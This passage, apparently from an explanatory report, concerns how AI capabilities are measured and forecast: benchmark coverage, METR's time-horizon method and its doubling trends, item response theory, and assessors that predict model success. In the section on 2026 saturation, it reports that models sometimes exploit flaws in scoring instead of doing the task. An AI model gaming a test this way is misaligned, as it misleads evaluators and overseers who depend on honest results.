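Existing tests only partly follow this design. Agents' Last Exam and RLI use real projects, but only ones their creators could grade. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since software can compare the copy with the original, but would reject a request to design a game with monsters, because no objective check could establish whether the result was right. This selection leaves out work where the main difficulty is deciding what to make, so scores may overstate how well AI would do those jobs.

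Choosing difficult tasks has the opposite effect. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and Sun and colleagues wanted projects that would take an expert substantial time. A model that fails most of these tasks may still do well on the shorter, routine assignments that make up much of a working week.

Old assignments can be cheap to obtain. RLI paid freelancers an average of $41 for projects that had taken them about 29 hours and cost the original clients about $600. Running the models can cost more. On AA-Briefcase, one task cost about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and over $31 with Claude Fable 5. At $31 a run, testing a model three times on each of 50 assignments would cost about $4,650. Expert time can add much more, because GDPval tasks took people about seven hours on average, and having professionals redo 50 of them for comparison would take about 350 hours.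 A firm that keeps its finished work can compare the models' output with that instead.

Judging the results is harder if experts disagree. Graders for *GDPval* choose the output they prefer, and SemiAnalysis points out that they agreed only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. If there were a right choice each time, with no ties, and graders made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work was better in 90% of cases would then score only about 76%, and the gaps between models would shrink by about a third. More graders can reduce random mistakes, but if experts want different things, the employer has to decide whose standard to apply. METR also has reviewers judge accepted human work, which at least shows how strict they are.

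Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval runs every model in the same scaffold and compares their outputs in pairs with each other, not with people's work. This produces a ranking of models but no success rate.

Benchmarks leave many kinds of work untested. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares agent benchmarks with the work people do and recommends more tests in neglected fields such as management and law. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of that study, GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark, and all the benchmarks together cover 56.5%. Even these figures may overstate how much work evaluators can predict performance on, because a benchmark can cover an activity with only a few tasks.

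Sun and colleagues listed 55 fields of digital work and found 13 that none of 16 earlier benchmarks covered. They counted MMLU's multiple-choice questions as covering 26 fields, although answering questions about a field is very different from working in it. Agents' Last Exam includes all 55 fields, but its public version guarantees only one task in each, which is too few to give a useful success rate for a whole field.

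An employer in a neglected field can still sample its own work to test a model, but the result applies only to the model and scaffold tested. When a new model comes out, the employer must either repeat the test or try to predict the new model's success rate from older results.

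## Forecasting later models from today's scores

An employer's test results describe one model, and developers release new models every few months. Forecasters therefore try to predict how models that don't exist yet will perform. They usually do so in four steps, and a distribution shift can enter at each one. The table uses METR's time horizon as an example:

| Step | METR's choice | What can shift |
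|---|---|---|
| Choose a scale | The time a skilled person needs for a task | What takes people longest may not be what models find hardest |
| Fit a trend | A line through models' results by release date | Other tasks or models may give a different slope |
| Extrapolate | The same line, continued | Developers may change how they train models |
| Translate | Test tasks stand in for professional work | Real work may be vaguer, messier or harder to check |

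Many people rely on this forecast. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems.

### Human time as a scale

Percentages are a poor scale for long forecasts because they stop at 100. A benchmark on which models already score 98% can't show much further progress. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* also points out that nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the models of 2035. So forecasters need a unit that means the same thing on old, easy tests and on new, hard ones.

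*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The researchers tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Picking out the shell script from four files takes a person about 3 seconds, converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests financial trades takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, but estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

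For each model, they fitted this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the success-curve formula with difficulty replaced by the logarithm of human time t, and ability replaced by the logarithm of the model's time horizon h. The slope β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Human time lets evaluators place a task on the scale before any model has attempted it.

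With logarithms to base 2, β averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles. For a model with a horizon of two hours, this gives:

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was usually four to six times shorter. The two horizons aren't independent, because two numbers determine the whole curve. A model that improves only on very long tasks can therefore get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short tasks.

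The 99% row is entirely extrapolated. METR estimates that measuring it directly would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people, and the chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't tell from the horizon which of these groups a new two-hour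 task belongs to.

### How well human time measures difficulty

Over the full range of METR's tasks, the logarithm of the time a task takes people accounts for about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rates. The longest tasks take people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any measure of difficulty would rank a day of programming as harder than choosing a file. This wide range probably helps explain why METR's result differs from that of Kordi and colleagues, who found that human measures of difficulty had almost no relation to model difficulty within most benchmarks.

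Over a narrower range, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models less well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

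This may have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and that OpenAI's o1, released that December, had one of 39 minutes. Most of that increase fell within the range where longer tasks were barely more difficult. This effect can't explain the rapid growth that followed, because later horizons were all well above 30 minutes.

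The scale also depends on whose time the evaluators measure. METR gave contractors several issues from one of its own software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were as expected from the contractors' times. One issue, which involved adding comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts. By these ratios, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. That range is very rough because it comes from only four comparisons.

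Length can be a bad guide to difficulty on other kinds of test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. This isn't a meaningful measure of ability, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, o1's success was unrelated to how much the client had paid. METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

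### One trend, several slopes

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Other data give other slopes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and models released since 2024 had a doubling time of 89 days on it. The last column below continues each trend from o3's 110 minutes to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, which takes about six and a half doublings:

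| Data | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | December 2028 |
| METR's tasks of a minute or more, models from 2023 to 2025 | 172 days | May 2028 |
| METR's tasks, models from 2024 | 143 days | November 2027 |
| METR's larger set, models since 2024 | 89 days | November 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days | July 2026 |

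The forecasts at the two ends of the table are almost two and a half years apart. Kwa and colleagues use the longest series for their own forecast, which has a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. They warn that this interval leaves out their main sources of uncertainty, which are future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work.

The SWE-bench figure shows how errors in estimated task length can change the measured rate of progress. Its task lengths are people's estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. METR timed its contractors on four tasks estimated at less than 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the estimates for easy tasks are much too short, weak models' horizons will be too, and progress since then will look faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on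 SWE-bench Verified and more than 6 minutes on METR's tasks. For o1, which could solve harder problems, the two horizons were 51 and 39 minutes.

### Whether the trend holds where the level differs

METR defends its forecast mainly by arguing that the growth rate of horizons matters much more than their current length. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days would lead to a one-month horizon after 4.8 years. That would take only 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, but another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. A forecast could therefore be roughly right despite large errors in any one model's horizon, or a large difference between software and other fields, as long as horizons grew at the same rate.

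To check whether they do, METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in other fields. Models' horizons on visual computer use, such as operating ordinary desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about two years of progress, which supports METR's defence.

However, growth rates varied widely in other fields. Horizons doubled about every 3 months on mock AIME problems but only about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Models could close a 50-fold gap in 17 months at the first rate but would need more than nine years at the second. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, so the exponential pattern seems to generalize across fields better than the doubling time does.

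Even the evidence on its shape is limited. For some benchmarks, METR had only overall scores and had to assume β was 0.6. Benchmark creators may also favour fields where they expect progress soon, and developers can easily train models on tasks that software can score. Self-driving was the only case that didn't come from a benchmark, and it had the slowest growth.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether progress was slower on the messier of their own tasks. They rated the tasks of a minute or more on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was novel, whether mistakes were hard to undo, and whether the task required real-time coordination. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But progress was equally fast on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an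 hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

This is reasonable evidence that moderate messiness lowers performance without changing how fast it improves. But the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so we can't tell from their tasks how fast models are improving at such work.

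An essay from Epoch AI uses chess to show how badly a trend from one field can mislead. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu calculated that if researchers had used chess to measure time horizons in the early 1990s, computers would have appeared capable of tasks that take people hours or days. Chess programs kept improving, but their progress didn't help predict when computers would be able to write software.

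### The ceiling reached in 2026

A fitted curve locates a model's horizon accurately only if the test has plenty of tasks shorter and longer than the horizon. By 2026, the best models were solving most of METR's longest tasks. METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

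The estimates became very uncertain as a result. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every 207 days, that interval spans about two years of progress. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected older models only slightly. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours measured on these tasks are unreliable.

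Cheating made the problem worse. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and evaluators have to decide how to count those attempts. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how they were counted. That is a difference of about 24 times, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where a task required judgement. When METR had them design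 new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that models perform worse on such tasks, but not how fast they are improving. If no model has yet produced a useful evaluation, every model's success rate is zero, which is not enough to estimate a trend.

### Forecasts from many benchmarks at once

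Forecasters can also avoid the ceiling of a single test by combining many. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is an early example of this approach. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to build it, such as computing power. Researchers had usually found these laws by training a series of models. Ruan and colleagues instead used the published results of about 100 existing models and found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences between them. They could then predict how GPT-4 would do on tasks for AI agents from its results on simpler tests and from weaker models' results on both the tests and the agent tasks.

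The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar purpose. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, which applies the success-curve formula to whole benchmarks. Each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the formula gives the model's expected score. Models don't all need to take the same tests, provided that the tests overlap. Here is a simple example with a slope of 1:

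| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 88% | Not tested |
| Middle | 50% | 88% |
| New | Not tested | 50% |

Model A's scores show that the middle benchmark is two units harder than the old one, and Model B's scores show that the new benchmark is two units harder than the middle one. Model B is therefore two units more able than Model A. The formula also predicts that Model A would score 12% on the new benchmark and Model B would score 98% on the old one. Forecasters can use this method to place models from many years on one scale, even if the earliest and latest have no test in common.

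An index like this has no natural unit, so a forecaster who predicts next year's value has to convert it into something useful, such as a score on a coding test. That conversion relies on how the index and the test were related among past models, and the relationship can be different for a new kind of model.

Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 improved much more on some tests than on others. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. It reported that R1 scored 90.8% on MMLU, only 2.3 points more than V3, but about twice as much as V3 on AIME. V3's MMLU score left little room for improvement, but R1's gain on AIME was still about seven times its gain on MMLU when measured in log-odds, which allow for that.

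A single index would place R1 moderately above V3. Forecasters who used it to predict R1's scores from older models' results would overestimate its MMLU score and underestimate its AIME score. Once several reasoning models have scores on both tests, forecasters can estimate the new relation between the tests, or use a statistical model with more than one ability. Neither method helps predict the scores of the first model of a new kind, because nobody yet has data on how its abilities differ.

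### When the pace itself changes

Extrapolation also assumes that progress will continue at its past rate, which Kwa and colleagues doubted. They suspected that horizons had grown faster since 2024 because developers were using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train models to carry out long series of actions. This training might keep growth fast, or it might give a one-time gain from the easiest improvements, after which growth would slow.

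*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

The most detailed evidence for 2026 concerns one company, and it suggests the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR plotted the test scores of Anthropic's models over time, the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. Extending the earlier line from that date would have predicted only about half of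 the next year's progress.

The next forecast depends on what caused the change. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, better models could speed up research further, and the line could keep getting steeper. If the acceleration came instead from a one-time improvement in training, the old pace might return.

Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reasons for caution. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate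 also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included the company's unreleased models.

Small differences in assumptions have large effects on distant forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR, plausible values of this number give arrival dates from 2028 to 2050 for the first fully automated programmer, and there is little data to choose between these values.

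### From a longer horizon to more work done

Even with a correct forecast of the horizon, we would not know how much work a future model will do. The Epoch essay, written when the best horizons were about an hour, asks why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. Its author went through emails he had received and found that a model would usually have lacked some of the information needed to reply. To answer one about a possible job, for example, it would have needed to know his schedule and whether he was interested. He argues that such tasks are bundled with others and are hard to hand over separately.

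A stricter standard of success can also shorten a model's time horizon, as it did when maintainers judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's code. A constant reduction would only push the forecast dates back, but METR's data aren't enough to establish that the reduction will stay the same for later models.

METR also warns that a model with twice the horizon won't necessarily save twice as much labour. It may need help half as often, but its mistakes are likely to be more complicated, so people may spend longer on each one. To forecast the time saved, researchers would have to measure how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, and checking the results.

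### How past forecasts turned out

The original seven-month doubling time implies that horizons would grow by a factor of 2.4 over nine months. METR reported that they grew about sixfold in the nine months after it published the paper, so the forecast was too low, even allowing for the wide margins of error. A doubling time of four months, which the paper's most recent data suggested, would have given a factor of 4.8.

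In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made a more specific prediction in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used release dates to predict a general rating of models' ability, then used that rating to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best agents to score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, and agents with simple scaffolds to score 54%. They thought the method might be too cautious because it left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

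The best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the prediction for the best agents was too high. Part of the reason may be the faulty problems that OpenAI found, which limit honest scores to about 84%. That limit was not visible in the earlier scores. The prediction for simple scaffolds was probably too low, since even the worst combination in Epoch's comparison of scaffolds scored about 55%.

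Expert forecasts have also been wrong. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, expected a top score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Models later reached 33%.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of METR's horizon over nine months | 2.4 times | About 6 times | Too low |
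| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, early 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Simple scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, early 2026 | 54% | 55% to 72% | Probably too low |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 14% | 33% | Too low |

Most of these test-score forecasts were too low, but forecasts of real work may tend to be too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the models completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would imply.

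If that difference persists, it will seriously weaken METR's defence, because tests and real work would differ in slope as well as level. But the comparison covers four months at one company. The staff also choose which tasks to give the models, and their choices may change as the models improve, so the data don't track a fixed set of tasks as a benchmark does.

Forecasters can test a method now by fitting it to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones, as Pimpale and colleagues did with 38 models. Kwa and colleagues did a similar check in reverse, fitting a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 and extending it back to 2019, and found that it agreed with the earlier models' results. Such checks can expose a method that fails even under stable conditions, but they provide much less assurance about a change in training that hasn't happened yet. For example, a method tested only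 on models from before 2024 could have passed every check and still have missed R1's jump on AIME.

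## Predicting new results from patterns in old ones

An evaluator can often test a new model on a few questions, whereas a forecaster has to predict the results of models that haven't been built yet. Several methods combine the new model's answers with records of how earlier models did to predict its results on questions it hasn't attempted. The evaluator can use earlier models' answers to estimate how hard each question is. Predictions are much worse for questions that no model has answered, because the evaluator has to judge their difficulty from the text alone.

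### Estimating difficulty and ability together

The success-curve formula comes from *item response theory*, a branch of psychometrics that treats both ability and difficulty as unknown. Researchers start with a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. They must estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together, because a model that solves 60% of its items may be strong if the items were hard, and an item that 60% of models solve may be hard if only strong models attempted it.

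A computer therefore estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once. It starts with rough guesses, uses the formula to calculate the probability of each answer in the table, and adjusts the guesses until the table as a whole is as probable as possible. Suppose the formula gives a model a 90% chance of answering an item correctly, but the model failed it. Lowering the model's estimated ability or raising the item's estimated difficulty would improve the fit. The computer will raise the difficulty if other models of similar ability also failed the item, and lower the ability if the model also failed other easy items.

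Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so researchers have to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to zero. Items that every model solved are also a problem, because the formula fits them best with an infinitely low difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues leave such items out of the fit and predict that a new model will solve them too. They also leave out items that every model failed, and predict that a new model will fail them.

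After the fit, the evaluator keeps the numbers for the items fixed. A new model answers a few items, the evaluator finds the ability that best explains those answers, and the formula then gives the model's chance of success on every other item. With very few answers, the ability estimate can be absurd. For example, a model that solved its first two items would get an infinite ability. Krumdick and colleagues avoid this by starting from the average ability of earlier models and adjusting it as answers come in.

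### Several abilities

When the formula gives each model several abilities, each item has a *loading* on each ability, which is a weight for how much the item depends on it. Krumdick and colleagues use a variant in which one general ability counts equally towards every item:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(general ability + Σ(loading × specific ability) − difficulty)))

Here is a model with a general ability of 2 and two specific abilities, X at +1 and Y at −1. All three items have a difficulty of 2, and a is 1:

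| Loading on X | Loading on Y | Sum in the inner brackets | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |

With only the general ability, the formula would give 50% for all three. The fit estimates the loadings from patterns in the answers, so the abilities have no names. Researchers may interpret X as "mathematics" if the items that load on it are mostly mathematical.

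### Choosing the next item

An evaluator who can ask only a few questions should choose ones whose answers are hard to predict. If a model is almost certain to solve an item, seeing it succeed adds little. Statisticians measure the value of an answer by its *Fisher information*, which in the version with one ability is a²p(1 − p). The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with an ability of 3:

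| Item difficulty | Discrimination (a) | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error after 16 such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.94 |

A test item gives the most information about a model's ability when the item's difficulty matches that ability, which the evaluator doesn't know at the start. In adaptive testing, the evaluator therefore updates an estimate of the ability after each answer and uses it to pick the next item.

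An item can be very informative about one ability and useless for measuring another. Krumdick and colleagues choose the item that should most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions they want to make. They expect this to favour items that reflect the general ability. They can also divide an item's value by the resources it is expected to use. For GPT-4o, an average question about faulty data tables used 60 times as many resources as one about world religions.

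### Sixteen items, 112 tasks

To test the method, Krumdick and colleagues built WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They fitted the formula to 55 of the models and treated the other ten as new, doing this for 20 random splits of the models. After 16 answers from a new model, they predicted its average scores on 112 other tasks with a mean error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 answers, the error was below 6 points. When the method also took into account how much text each item required, the amount a model had to process to bring the error down to 7 points fell from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

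This is a good result for so few answers. Sixteen random items from a single task would estimate that task's score with a standard error of about 12 points, and here 16 answers were used to predict scores on 112 tasks. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the researchers checked each prediction against 128 items. Even someone who knew that a model's true success rate was 70% would have missed its measured score by about 3 points on average.

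The advantage shrinks as the evaluator collects more answers. With about 1,000 items, a separate linear regression for each target task did better than the version of the method that chose all its items in advance. The errors also varied between tasks and models. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. Its strengths presumably differed from the pattern among the other models, and a method based on shared patterns should do worst on such models.

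### What "held out" means here

The 112 tasks were new to the ten test models, but the other 55 models had already answered all of the items. The researchers therefore had a difficulty, a discrimination and a set of loadings for nearly every item, and they used these numbers to choose which 16 questions to ask. So WILD shows how well an evaluator can predict a new model's results on tests that many other models have taken. This can save a lot of money on testing, but it doesn't help with tasks that no model has been tested on.

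The evaluator doesn't know how hard the items in a new task are, so even an exact measure of the model's ability wouldn't be enough to predict its score, and testing it on more questions from old tests wouldn't help. The evaluator could measure the new task's difficulty by having dozens of models attempt it, but testing only the model of interest would take less work.

The random divisions also made the predictions easier by putting related models and tasks on both sides. Of the 65 models, 17 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and all but three share a developer with at least one other model, so the fit usually included close relatives of the "new" models. About four in ten of the tasks large enough to count are single subjects from MMLU or MMLU-Pro, so the method could use answers about biology at one level to predict a biology score at another. Leaving whole developers and benchmarks out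 of the fit would be a stricter test.

The main analysis also left out reasoning models, because they are expensive to run and have extra settings. In a small pilot, Krumdick and colleagues used answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight tasks to predict its scores on eight others, all from different benchmarks. The predictions were not clearly worse when the model reasoned at length. This is encouraging, but the pilot tested only one model, and the eight target tasks didn't include competition mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 departed most from the pattern of earlier models. WILD contains AIME problems, but only 30 from each year, too few to count in the main results.

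### Predicting from the text of an item

When no model has attempted an item, an evaluator can train an *assessor*, a second model that predicts success from the item's features. Typically, software turns the text of each item into an embedding, and the assessor learns from past results which kinds of items a model tends to fail.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, compared two ways of predicting new results from old ones. A specific assessor learns from one model's answers to thousands of items. A generic assessor learns from many models' answers, and its only information about a new model is that model's results on about 100 reference items. The researchers tested both on a collection of 37,529 reasoning questions, using OpenAI's older models to predict GPT-4's results, and on a smaller collection with 30 models from various developers.

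On familiar kinds of questions, the generic assessor did almost as well as the specific one, although it needed far fewer answers from the new model. A random set of reference items worked about as well as a carefully chosen one. This agrees with WILD, where most of the simpler ways of choosing items were no better than choosing at random once the evaluator had about 64 answers.

Predictions were worse when the researchers held out a whole type of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. In some of these tests, even the specific assessor did poorly. OpenAI's embeddings, which had given the best predictions on familiar questions, often did worse on new types than much simpler summaries of the words. Rich features may have helped the assessors learn details of the training questions that didn't apply elsewhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that better features might improve predictions,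 but that there may be a limit to how predictable current models are.

### How many items can a user safely accept?

AUROC shows whether an assessor can rank items, but not whether the ranking is good enough to use. A model can also be perfectly predictable but useless, if it always fails. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each model and assessor as a pair. The assessor rejects items if it predicts that the model is too likely to fail on them, and *PredictaBoard* measures the model's accuracy only on the rest. An *accuracy-rejection curve* plots this accuracy against the share of items rejected.

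Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 items, and an assessor ranks the items from most to least likely to succeed:

| Items accepted | Solved | Accuracy on accepted items |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Top 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Top 75 | 60 | 80% |
| All 100 | 70 | 70% |

A user who can tolerate a 20% error rate can give the model 75 of the 100 items, one who can tolerate 10% can give it 50, and one who can tolerate only 5% can give it about 25. *PredictaBoard* calls this share the *predictably valid region*. If the assessor guessed at random, the model's accuracy on the accepted items would stay near 70% however many items the assessor rejected, so none of these users could rely on the model.

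The researchers trained assessors for 41 models on MMLU-Pro. Most assessors did little better than chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best model, a version of GPT-4o, solved about 75% of the questions, so an assessor had to remove only some of its failures to reach 80% accuracy. Requiring 90% made the valid region much smaller, and beyond 95% it almost disappeared. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors hadn't trained on, the regions were smaller still, and the best pairs of model and assessor were not the ones that had done best on MMLU-Pro.

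*PredictaBoard* cites an online challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted whether GPT-4 would answer correctly. They did only slightly better than guessing, so asking people to make the predictions isn't an obvious alternative.

All of these assessors used easily computed features, such as word counts and embeddings, so more meaningful features might still predict better. Zhou and colleagues instead trained assessors on the demand levels of items.

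### Predicting the difficulty of agent tasks

Good predictions would save the most money on AI agent tasks, which can take hours to run. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) tries to estimate how hard such tasks are without running any agent on them. Krsteski and Meyer used results from 497 combinations of model and scaffold on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, web browsing and computer security. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from agents' successes and failures, then tried to predict that difficulty from the task's description.

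One group of features measured uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about a task, and a smaller model then processed this text and predicted each next token. The more widely its predictions were spread over different tokens, the more uncertain it was. The researchers compared predicted and actual difficulty within each benchmark by rank correlation:

| Features | Other tasks from the benchmark available for training | Benchmark entirely new |
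|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

By the same estimate as for the word puzzles, the combined features put about 64% of random pairs of tasks in the right order on a familiar benchmark and about 58% on a new one. This may be useful because the researchers estimate that the method uses 25 times fewer tokens than running agents ten times on each task. It could help someone sort candidate tasks for an existing benchmark, but it is too weak to replace test runs on a new one.

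Krsteski and Meyer also found that AUROC can make such predictions look much better than they are. They know of only one earlier study that predicted results on agent tasks this way, *Agent Psychometrics* by Ge and colleagues (2026), which covered coding and used AUROC. When results from many agents are pooled, a random success is likely to come from a strong agent and a random failure from a weak one. A method that used the agents' abilities but treated all tasks as equally difficult therefore still had an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, and using difficulties estimated from the actual results raised it to 0.937.

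*PredictaBoard* avoids the first of these problems by scoring each model separately. But when an evaluator tests a single model on many benchmarks at once, an assessor can still get a high AUROC by only identifying which benchmark each question comes from and predicting the model's average score on that benchmark. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues' word-based baseline did well on familiar tasks but no better than chance on new benchmarks, for which it had no averages.

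### Asking models about their own chances

An evaluator can also ask the model to rate its own answers, usually for confidence, but models tend to be overconfident. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales from psychology. These included how much effort the question required, how able the model was to answer it, and how pleasant it was.

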